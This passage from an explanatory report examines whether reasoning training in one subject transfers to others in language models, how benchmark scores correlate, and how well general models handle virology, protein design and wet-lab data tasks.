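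People can also know something and fail to use it, as Gick and Holyoak's students did until someone gave them a hint. Similarly, a language model fresh from pre-training can have the facts a question requires and still fail to work through it, or even to give a clear answer. Practice at working carefully through problems in one subject might then help in all of them, much as the hint helped the students.

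The last cause is skill that lives in the hands and eyes. Here a model is worse off than a person, because practice on written problems adds nothing to whatever record of such skill its training data contained. (A later section covers laboratory skill.)

### What should the experiments find?

If this comparison is right, three things should follow:

- Practice in one subject should raise a model's scores in other subjects that pre-training covered well, and do much less for subjects it covered thinly.
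- The gains should be larger on questions that need careful working than on questions that need particular facts, since mathematics problems contain no facts about medicine.
- Practice in several subjects together should produce a model that is good at all of them, because the model does not have to divide a limited number of hours between them.

If models' skills were as narrow as those of human experts, mathematics practice would barely change their science scores, just as memory exercises did almost nothing to improve children's reasoning.

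### Practice in mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models, meaning models that anyone can download. Developers had trained all of them to be good at mathematics. Some had used reinforcement learning. Others had used imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce worked answers, usually from a stronger model. (Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning.)

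To compare the models, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. They first calculated how much each score had changed as a proportion of the score before training, and averaged this over a group of tests:

ΔR = average of (score after − score before) ÷ score before

They then divided the result for other subjects by the result for mathematics:

Transferability Index = (ΔR for other tests ÷ ΔR for mathematics tests) × 100

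An index of 100 means the other scores grew by the same proportion as the mathematics scores, and a negative index means the other scores fell. Models trained by reinforcement learning had consistently higher indices than models trained by imitation, whose scores on everyday tasks such as following instructions often fell.

The models in this survey differed in size, design and training data, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They used Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) that had been through pre-training but little or no post-training. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another to imitate a larger model's answers, using the same mathematics problems for both.

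| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Healthcare questions (HeadQA) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
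| Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Reinforcement learning raised every score in the table. The science score rose by 15 points, although the model had not practised any science questions. Imitation raised the science score almost as much but damaged several other skills.

The Transferability Index is a poor summary of these results. Its formula gives about 84 for reinforcement learning and 86 for imitation when applied to the published scores for programming, planning, science and healthcare. Huan and colleagues report 79.6 and 68.6, which do not follow from their formula. Nearly all of each calculated value comes from the planning test, where the model started so low that its score grew more than fivefold. Without that test, the index is 15 for reinforcement learning and about zero for imitation. Cheng, Huang and colleagues later tested the same base model on ACPBench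 and got 54.3% before any training, so the low starting score probably reflects how Huan and colleagues ran the test. Gains in percentage points are less sensitive to such problems.

Some of the apparent forgetting is also misleading. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 2.3% has probably stopped giving answers in the required form. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained the same base model by imitation, and it scored 0% on one science test. But its GPQA score rose from 42.4% to 56.1%, so it is very unlikely to have lost its knowledge of science.

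### Is imitation really worse?

Reinforcement learning plausibly has an advantage over imitation because the model practises on its own attempts, so training mostly changes how often it uses each approach it already had. A model trained by imitation has to copy another model's habits, including those unrelated to mathematics. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal activity less than imitation did.

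Comparisons between reinforcement learning and imitation usually favour reinforcement learning by giving it more material. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that a model trained by imitation often sees one worked answer per problem, whereas reinforcement learning in their set-up used eight attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on mathematics and tested it on twelve general reasoning tests. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitation did worse with one answer per problem, but about as well when given as many answers as reinforcement learning had used, roughly 138,000. Even answers with a wrong result helped, perhaps because many of their steps were correct.

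Hou and colleagues think the larger set helped because it included more of the rarer ways to solve a problem. But most of the successful training answers came from a copy of the model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning still contributed to the result. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also found weak transfer from imitation after short training and a different outcome after longer training. The method of training therefore matters less than it first appeared, and the amount and variety of practice matter more.

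### Subjects the model has read about

Cheng, Hao and colleagues tested transfer among six subjects: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, tables of data, and "simulation", which meant working out what a program would do without running it. For each subject, they used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of Qwen2.5, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 problems from that subject. They then tested every copy on all six.

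Practice in other subjects raised scores in mathematics, programming and science, but scores in logic, tables and simulation improved little unless the model had practised that subject itself. The pattern was very similar at both model sizes. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that pre-training had included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so practice of almost any kind could draw this knowledge out. This matches the first prediction.

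They did not measure how much of each subject the model had read, though, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Difficulty could account for part of the pattern. Even within mathematics and programming, practice in other subjects raised scores on easier tests much more than on harder ones, and some of the logic and simulation tests were the hardest of all.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found exceptions in a later experiment, *Transferability for General Reasoning*, which trained small models on a similar set of six subjects. Practice with tables raised the simulation score by 14.6 points, while the same amount of practice in mathematics raised it by only 5.0. Simulation could evidently benefit from practice in another subject, provided it was the right subject. Mathematics, which developers use more than any other subject for this kind of training, was among the subjects that helped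 the others least.

### Methods and facts

The second prediction was that methods would spread further than facts. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning, on tests that included law, finance and medicine. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the subjects the models had practised and fell by 3.2 points in the others. In those other subjects, 12 of the 18 models got worse, and the changes ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24.

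Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on 40,000 problems each: one on mathematics, one on programming, and one on questions from other subjects that depend heavily on knowledge. Training on mathematics improved programming, but training on either mathematics or programming lowered scores in the knowledge-heavy subjects.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to the form of the reasoning. Mathematics and programming both proceed by strict logical steps, while a legal question may require someone to weigh conflicting evidence. The third copy's results suggest a simpler explanation. After training on 40,000 knowledge questions, the copy had improved at mathematics but become slightly worse at the knowledge tests. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, so it can work only if the model already gets some right. A model this small may never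 have stored enough law or medicine to do that.

Some of these knowledge scores are also unreliable. One model trained on finance fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on a medical test where every answer is yes, no or maybe. Random guessing would score far higher than that, so the test was measuring something other than medical knowledge.

There is better evidence that methods spread. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained models to write and run short programs while solving mathematics problems. The models then used programs in other subjects, including physics and biology. On GPQA, their 32-billion-parameter model scored 46.4%, compared with 35.1% for a model of the same size that had the tool but not this training.

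Many scientific tasks involve writing a short program to calculate something, so the transfer of this skill between them fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements. Controlled comparison carried over between biology and psychology in a similar way in Harrison and Schunn's experiment. A program can calculate the pressure of a gas in a chemical reaction, but it is little help if the model cannot identify the reaction.

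### Why do the results conflict?

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found hardly any transfer from mathematics to science. They trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on mathematics. Performance on unfamiliar mathematics tests improved steadily, but scores in science and programming hardly changed at any size, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, mathematics practice had added 15 points in science.

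Transfer between two subjects can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model, each on 5,000 problems from a single subject. The table shows how many percentage points training on each subject added to the score on each test.

| Practised subject | Mathematics test | Science test (GPQA) | Logic test | Puzzle test |
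|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Practice in any subject improved performance in mathematics, and logic problems helped almost as much as mathematics problems. Performance in science improved much more with practice in science than with practice in mathematics. A study that trained a model on science and tested it on mathematics would therefore find strong transfer, while one that trained the same model on mathematics and tested it on science would find weak transfer. The second study is more relevant to whether excellence in mathematics implies excellence in biology.

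GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. The model began at about 10%, which means it was often failing to give a usable answer. Practice in mathematics raised its score to 19.6%, which is still below guessing, so the nine-point gain may have nothing to do with science.

Hou and colleagues reported a similar result. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised their model's score from 9.2% to 45.7% on MMLU-Pro, a test of many academic subjects with up to ten possible answers per question. Mathematics problems cannot have taught it so much about the other subjects. Much of that knowledge must have been in the model already, and the training must have taught the model to use it.

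A model that already answers questions properly has less of this easy improvement left. Hu and colleagues chose models that could already follow instructions and found little transfer. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models on the same mathematics problems. One was a Qwen base model, and the other was Gemma, an open model that Google had already trained to follow instructions. Averaged over 1,024 attempts at each question, Qwen's GPQA score rose from 36.7% to 46.0%, while Gemma's went from 39.0% to 38.6%. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not prove that the starting point caused the difference.

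The starting point can't explain everything either, because Tan and colleagues found flat science scores in both base models and models that could already follow instructions. Their prompts specified exactly how to present each answer, which may have removed the easy improvement that comes from learning the format. They also used only 200 science questions. At a score of 40%, that gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so a gain of a few points would have been hard to detect.

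Nearly identical experiments can give different results. Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems and reported a gain of 15 points on GPQA. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained the same model on problems from the same collection and found a gain of 5 or 9 points, depending on how they ran the test. Practice in mathematics probably helps a base model with science questions, but the size of the gain is uncertain, and it seems to be much smaller for a model that has already learned to answer questions.

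### Does practice add knowledge or draw it out?

One way to find out what a model can already do is to let it try the same question many times. The chance of at least one correct answer rises with the number of attempts, just as it rises with the number of entrants in a prize contest. A model that solves a problem only 2% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B-Base before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The base model could rarely solve BoxNet, a planning puzzle.

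| Test | Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 64 | Solved within 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Before | 15.7% | 66.1% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2024 | After | 33.5% | 74.2% | 83.3% |
| BoxNet | Before | 3.8% | 25.2% | 34.0% |
| BoxNet | After | 9.9% | 33.9% | 51.0% |

The base model could solve two-thirds of the AIME problems within 64 attempts. Lucky guesses explain little of this, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Training doubled the model's success rate on the first attempt, but the trained model solved 2 fewer of the 30 problems when given 1,024 attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. Still, on this test the training seems to have made existing ability more reliable without extending it.

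On BoxNet, by contrast, the trained model solved more problems however many attempts it had. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found the same when they trained models on all six subjects and tested them on a logic puzzle that pre-training had probably seldom covered. These results don't prove that training teaches new skills where pre-training left gaps. An approach that a model takes once in 100,000 attempts would probably not appear in 1,024, and training could make it common without creating it.

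Cheng, Huang and colleagues also sorted the model's answers to 240 questions by the main idea behind each solution. After training, the model used an average of 2.7 approaches per question, down from 3.2, though 13% of its answers took an approach that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the base model.

They propose that training changes which approaches a model tends to use, and that these tendencies carry over to other subjects. Performance in a new subject improves if the same approaches work there and falls if they don't, which is called negative transfer. For example, one test requires a single, precisely formatted request to an outside tool. The base model gave a correct request for facts about axolotls. After training on mathematics, it gave the same request but then made up the tool's reply and repeated the request, so the answer was marked wrong. Its score on the whole test fell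 from 30.9% to 22.7%.

Another kind of training gives further evidence that models learn ways of working along with the subject they practise. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a "student" model attempted problems and a "teacher" model rated every word of the student's attempts. Problems that the teacher failed on all four tries were as useful for training as problems it always solved, so the students were not simply learning correct answers. When teacher and student came from the same base model, training on mathematics problems alone could bring the student close to the teacher's level in programming and science.

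The effect worked in both directions. One teacher was good at mathematics but worse than its student at science, and its lessons lowered the student's science score even when they contained only mathematics problems. A person who learns algebra from someone who is bad at chemistry does not become worse at chemistry.

If a model has had little practice in answering questions, a low score is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge. Fairly brief training in a harmless subject might draw out existing knowledge and raise the score.

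### Practising everything at once

The third prediction matters most in practice, because a developer who wants a broadly skilled model can train it on many subjects instead of relying on transfer. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained one model on all 18,000 of their problems. In each of the six subjects, it did about as well as, or better than, a model trained only on that subject. This took six times as much practice as training a single-subject model, which a developer can provide but a student with a fixed number of hours could not fit in.

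Yang, Wang and colleagues found the same for mathematics, science and logic. A model trained on all three together scored 80% in mathematics, 40% in science and 95% in logic. Models trained on only one of these subjects scored 83%, 38% and 88% in their own subject, respectively.

The order of practice made a large difference when a model practised the subjects one after another. A model that practised mathematics and then science scored 83% in mathematics and 41% in science. With the order reversed, the scores were 78% in mathematics and 25% in science. The model would have scored 38% in science if training had stopped before mathematics, so the later practice removed much of what the model had gained in science. Mixing the subjects largely avoided this loss.

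These results show that a model can become skilled in many subjects much more easily than a person can. No person could practise six subjects and match a specialist in each. But a model can learn this way only where a computer can mark the answers, so it could excel in all such subjects while remaining mediocre at specialist laboratory work.

### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 40 billion parameters, and the most capable commercial models are far stronger than any of them. Results on the effect of size are mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in the subject they practised than in other subjects, so the gap widened. Tan and colleagues found no transfer to science even at 72 billion parameters. But Chen and colleagues' bigger model gained more from learning to use programs than their smaller one did, 11 points on GPQA compared with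 7.

Newer models may also behave differently. *ROSS* (2026) took a 35-billion-parameter model that had already been through extensive training and trained it further on mathematics alone. All of the model's scores outside mathematics improved, a better result than Hu and colleagues obtained with older and smaller models. However, those scores covered programming, following instructions and using tools, but not science.

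All the tests in this section also consist of short questions with known answers. Real research takes weeks, and the researcher has to choose the question, notice when something has gone wrong and decide what to try next. A ten-point gain on GPQA does not show whether practice in one science would help a model carry out a long project in another.

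## Is a model that is strong in one science strong in the others?

Researchers can compare many finished models to learn whether those that are strong in one science tend to be strong in others. Experiments that train a model in a single subject cannot show this, because developers train their commercial models on many subjects at once. If the models that do best in physics also tend to do best in biology, an assessor can use a physics score to predict a biology score, even if training in physics never improved any model's biology.

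### How closely do scores on different tests agree?

Epoch AI collects scores on benchmarks, standard tests that developers use to compare models. For every pair among 17 benchmarks, it ranked the models tested on both and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

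The categories were mathematics, programming, reasoning and "other", so the figure of 0.68 does not directly describe two sciences such as physics and virology. Some pairs of benchmarks may have had as few as five models in common.

Epoch AI warns that the correlations depend heavily on which models are compared. One benchmark includes scores for models from GPT-2 XL, from 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025. Almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Rankings tend to agree less when all the models are from about the same time, just as doctors' scores on different cases correlate less when all the doctors are experienced.

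### One large component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes many benchmarks together using principal component analysis. This method gives each benchmark a weight, multiplies each of a model's scores by the weight for that benchmark, and adds the results to produce one number per model. The weights are those that make this number account for as much of the variation in all the scores as possible. The method then finds another set of weights, unrelated to the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and repeats this step until no variation is left.

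If p tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (p − 1)r) / p

With only two tests, the first component accounts for at least half of the variation in scores, even if the tests are unrelated. With 30 tests, it accounts for about 3% if they are unrelated and 52% if each pair correlates at 0.5. Epoch AI's first component accounted for about half the variation in a collection of 39 benchmarks (minus a few older ones), which is a large share for that many tests.

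The component's weights were all positive and fairly similar: 0.30 for graduate-level science questions, 0.29 for a programming test and 0.25 for hard mathematics. A model with a high score on this component therefore tends to be good at everything the benchmarks cover. Psychologists call such a dimension a general factor. Its size is uncertain here because many models had not been tested on every benchmark. Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may have made the scores look more alike than they are.

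The second component was much smaller and only just distinguishable from chance. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but relatively weak at understanding images and at the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

### One ability, or many that improve together?

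Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise this ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each of them, but they improve them all at about the same time because customers want models that can do many things.

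Both explanations predict high correlations between benchmarks, and AI's history includes examples of each. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's go-playing program, beat the best human players but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet they outperformed systems built for particular language tasks.

Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and long tasks, and its 2024 and 2025 models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Anthropic's newest model has since solved open problems in black hole physics, but this fits either explanation, because Anthropic may have raised a general ability or worked harder on physics.

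Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which Epoch AI considers stronger evidence that abilities are separate. The training experiments with open models suggest that abilities are partly shared and partly separate. Training on one subject often helped with others, but unevenly, and training on all the subjects together helped far more reliably.

The difference matters most to an assessor when a developer trains a model in an unusual way. As long as developers improve every subject together, physics scores will predict biology scores in either world. But if one developer trains a model intensively in biology and neglects physics, then in the contingent world the model could be excellent at biology and look ordinary on every physics test. An assessor who relied on the usual correlation would underestimate its ability in biology.

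### Is a single factor enough?

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the scores of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, counting a model more than once if it ran at different levels of reasoning effort. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average, and the first component accounted for 79% of the variation. The four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work did not form a separate factor.

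Zhu then set aside one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other 11. Three factors predicted scores better than one, both on the four professional benchmarks and on the other eight. The improvement on the professional benchmarks was small, about 4% of the variation in scores, and it reversed when Zhu used a different family of statistical methods. Still, a single factor can evidently dominate a set of tests while leaving out information that helps predict scores.

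The number of factors also depends on the researcher's rule for deciding when the remaining variation is noise. Zhu mentions one earlier study that found three factors in 27 tasks and another that found eight in 44 benchmarks.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 open models and six benchmarks. They favour a structure with one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. On data held back from the analysis, this structure predicted a higher chance of success for a correct answer than for a wrong one 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a general factor alone.

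Six separate factors with no general ability also reached 95%, but they fit the relationships between benchmarks less well. Many of the 4,000 models are modified copies of a few originals, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

A more basic dispute concerns what the general factor is. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it is largely a proxy for a model's size. According to Zhu, Kearns found that the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he removed the effect of size. Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release date instead and found that it accounted for half the variation in the main factor.

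The general factor may still be real, since larger and newer models may be more able in general. But these findings make it less useful for comparing models of similar size and age, because size and age already predict much of a model's score on it.

### Comparing only the best models

Suppose that a physics test and a biology test correlate at 0.68, and that scores on both follow the usual bell curve. (Epoch AI's figures are correlations between rankings, so applying them in this way is only approximate.) If we measure scores in standard deviations from the average, then

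expected biology score = 0.68 × physics score

A model that is one standard deviation above average in physics should be about 0.68 above average in biology. Individual models will differ from this prediction by a typical amount, or residual spread, of

√(1 − 0.68²) = 0.73

About 95% of such models would therefore score between 0.76 below and 2.12 above average in biology. Roughly one in six would be below average in biology despite being well above average in physics.

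Now suppose that an assessor compares only the leading models, whose physics scores vary half as much. The relationship between the two subjects hasn't changed, so differences in physics now produce a spread of only 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.34 in the biology scores. The unexplained spread is still 0.73. The correlation falls to

0.34 / √(0.34² + 0.73²) = 0.42

The table extends the example to a group whose physics scores vary a quarter as much.

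| Variation in physics scores | Correlation | Variation in biology explained | Chance that the better of two models in physics is also better in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.68 | 46% | 74% |
| Half as much | 0.42 | 18% | 64% |
| A quarter as much | 0.23 | 5% | 57% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that a safe proxy task should explain at least 25% of the variation in the results an assessor wants to predict. The physics test would easily meet this standard across all models, but it would fail among the leading models, whose dangers assessors most need to judge.

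A narrower range of scores may also explain some of the apparent decline of the general factor. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) divided models by release date and analysed their scores on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, programming and two kinds of mathematics.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
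| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as growing specialisation, because the last period began when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering, but four models are far too few to establish this, as he acknowledges. If four models had unrelated scores on four tests, the first component would still typically account for about 60% of the variation. The newest models also scored close to full marks on some of these tests, which left little room for their scores to differ.

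The leading models can all be strong in every science even if their scores in different sciences are only weakly correlated. A model could rank last among them in biology and still be better at it than every model from two years earlier. An assessor deciding whether a model can replace a specialist needs to know how well it does the specialist's work, and its rank among other models is a poor guide to that.

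### The Virology Capabilities Test

Epoch AI suggests testing which of its two scenarios is true with a benchmark that measures something unusual and whose answers models did not see in training. The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to this than most benchmarks. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, and its makers tried to choose questions whose answers are not on the internet.

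In June 2025, Epoch AI reported that expert virologists had averaged 22.1% on a test of questions from their own specialities, even with internet access, and that leading models had done better. In April 2026, SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, assessed a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than any expert had. SecureBio also gave the model three other biology tests.

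| Test | GPT-5.5 | Earlier models that scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular biology methods | 56.2% | Claude Opus 4 |
| Selected human pathogens | 64.7% | Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.4 |
| Rare expert knowledge | 53.2% | GPT-5.2 Pro (63.2%), GPT-5.4 (57.2%), GPT-5.2 (56.2%) |

The models in the last column refused to answer some questions, and SecureBio scored only the questions they answered, so some of these comparisons are unreliable. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the pathogen questions. Even so, the best model in virology was not the best on rare expert knowledge, although both tests cover biology and come from the same organisation. Rankings of leading models can evidently change within a single science.

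The scores have continued to rise. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a model that OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026. The model scored higher on three of the four knowledge tests than any model SecureBio had tested before.

It is hard to tell how much of this progress came from general ability. But developers have little reason to train a model for high scores on the virology test, because they may then have to take expensive precautions. According to Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4's biological abilities were the main reason Anthropic introduced stricter protections in 2025. Progress on this test is therefore some evidence that skill from other training carries over to specialist virology.

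But the other training may have included a lot of biology. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* describes a specialised model for life sciences research, which approved organisations worldwide have been able to use since September 2026. Broad training in biology could raise a virology score without making the model better at anything else. To separate the two causes, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without practice in biology, then test both on virology.

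The experts' low scores also make it harder to compare models with people. Working virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, so a high score is evidently not necessary for success in a laboratory, and it may not be sufficient either. Epoch AI considers a poor result on such tests good evidence that a model adds little risk, but it considers a good result ambiguous because the tests leave out much of the real work.

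### Which biology questions still tell models apart?

Assessors cannot compare leading models with questions that all of them answer correctly. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, examined this problem at RAND. "Dual-use" biology is knowledge that people can use either for legitimate research or to cause harm. They used item response theory, a method that estimates how able each model is and how difficult each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a simple version,

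chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A model one unit more able has a 73% chance, so the question separates the two well. On a question three units easier, their chances are 95% and 98%, and it would take hundreds of such questions to show reliably which model is better.

Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information, but that some harder tasks still distinguish between models. Recent gains have been concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risks.

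This is evidence against the reassuring idea that newer models have improved only on textbook questions, but it does not show why they improved. Models have little room to improve on easy tasks, so gains from either general ability or targeted training would appear mainly on hard ones. The scores also cannot confirm the theory that these tasks are relevant to real-world risk.

### General models that design proteins

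A model can also show its ability by producing something that works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes how general-purpose models designed the shapes and chemical sequences of new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Biologists usually design proteins with specialised AI models trained on large numbers of known proteins.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), describes a laboratory test of small proteins that GPT-6.2 designed to attach to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the sequences and selected the candidates. The company Onava made and tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets.

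The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a success rate of 19%. The two figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is imprecise. It also does not isolate GPT-6.2's ability, because the specialised models did part of the work.

In a second experiment, GPT models wrote new sequences for parts of existing antibodies. Of 182 redesigned sequences for one type of antibody, 128 (70%) attached to the target. This is much easier than inventing a protein, because the original antibody already worked.

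OpenAI also compared the models on a computer test in which they had to design proteins around a given structural feature. An unreleased internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs and RFdiffusion with 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. No laboratory has yet confirmed these results by experiment.

The method suggests that general ability contributed. According to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), the models combined knowledge of mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology as they reasoned and wrote programs. Designing a protein's shape is partly a geometry problem, so a model that is good at geometry and programming already has some of the skills it needs. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements would predict transfer here.

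However, the models were weak at predicting a protein's structure from its sequence. Specialised models have an advantage on this task because they have learned from many known structures. According to the summary, the general models may also have memorised parts of some benchmarks. OpenAI may have trained them on protein problems too, in which case their success would be weaker evidence that skill transfers from other subjects. The results show that a general model can compete with specialised ones on some biological design tasks, but not how much biology training this required.

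Results also varied widely between targets. Of the 35 successful small proteins, 18 attached to the same target, while another target had only one. Attachment is just an early step in developing a useful protein. Researchers would still have to test whether the protein attaches to anything else, remains stable, has the intended biological effect and is safe.

### Similar questions, different results

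Even an accurate score for a whole subject may not predict how a model will do on a particular problem. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions came in groups of four that required the same skill and were equally difficult, but differed in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture.

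The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to answer all four versions of a question correctly, four times each, their average success rate was 85.8%.

Some fall is inevitable when one mistake in 16 attempts counts as failure, so we need to know whether the mistakes occur together. One of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a 93.8% chance of answering a given question correctly four times in a row. If its failures on the different versions were completely unrelated, its success rate for whole groups would be

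0.938⁴ = 0.77

If the model failed because it lacked certain skills, it would fail every version in the same few groups, and its success rate would stay near 94%. The actual rate was 80.5%, much closer to what unrelated failures would produce. Kelly and colleagues found the same pattern in the other leading models, where failing one version only weakly predicted failing the rest.

Different models often failed the same version, so chance alone does not explain these failures. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with one version, but the models made hardly any errors on the other three. Something specific to that version made it hard. Similarly, doctors who do well with one patient may do badly with the next.

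The test probably exaggerates how inconsistent models are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The questions are also elementary and not about science. Still, if a model fails one virology question, an assessor cannot safely infer that it would fail a slightly different one.

How difficult people find a question is also a poor guide to how well a model will answer it. Human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64 across question categories, so models tended to do worse where people did better. People made the most mistakes in logical deduction, which models almost always got right. The models' weakest categories included counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Visual errors accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers.

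More time to reason did little to correct these errors. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's success rate for whole groups of mathematical and symbolic questions from 55.1% to 97.5%, but for visual questions only from 66.8% to 69.9%. A model like this could be highly reliable in a science that consists mostly of calculation and much less reliable in one that depends on interpreting images.

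## Can general AI systems supply the laboratory skill that specialists have?

Wet-lab specialists need manual skill, and they also need to judge what a result means and what to do next. A language model can offer this judgement, but it needs a person or a robot to handle the samples. Researchers have tested how well models judge experiments on their own, and whether people do better laboratory work with a model's help.

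### Reading raw results

OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data, in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026). OpenAI and the enzyme design company Ligo took the tasks from real experiments, according to DeepTech's Chinese news report *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026). Scientific papers usually include the clearest charts available, but everyday laboratory work also involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. In the benchmark, a model has to interpret microscope images or instrument readings, notice errors and decide whether the evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion.

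GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points, compared with 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautioned that the higher score does not make the model's laboratory judgement reliable. In one task, GPT-6 Astra correctly distinguished two patterns in an image but matched them to the wrong samples, so it chose the wrong bacterial colony. In another, which involved counting colonies on a plate, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. These counting errors can partly cancel out, so a model could report a nearly correct total after misreading much of the plate.

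Kelly and colleagues found that visual errors caused most of the leading models' mistakes on easy questions. BioBasicsBench suggests that the same weakness affects practical biology, where a specialist must often judge a sample by its appearance.

### Choosing the next experiment

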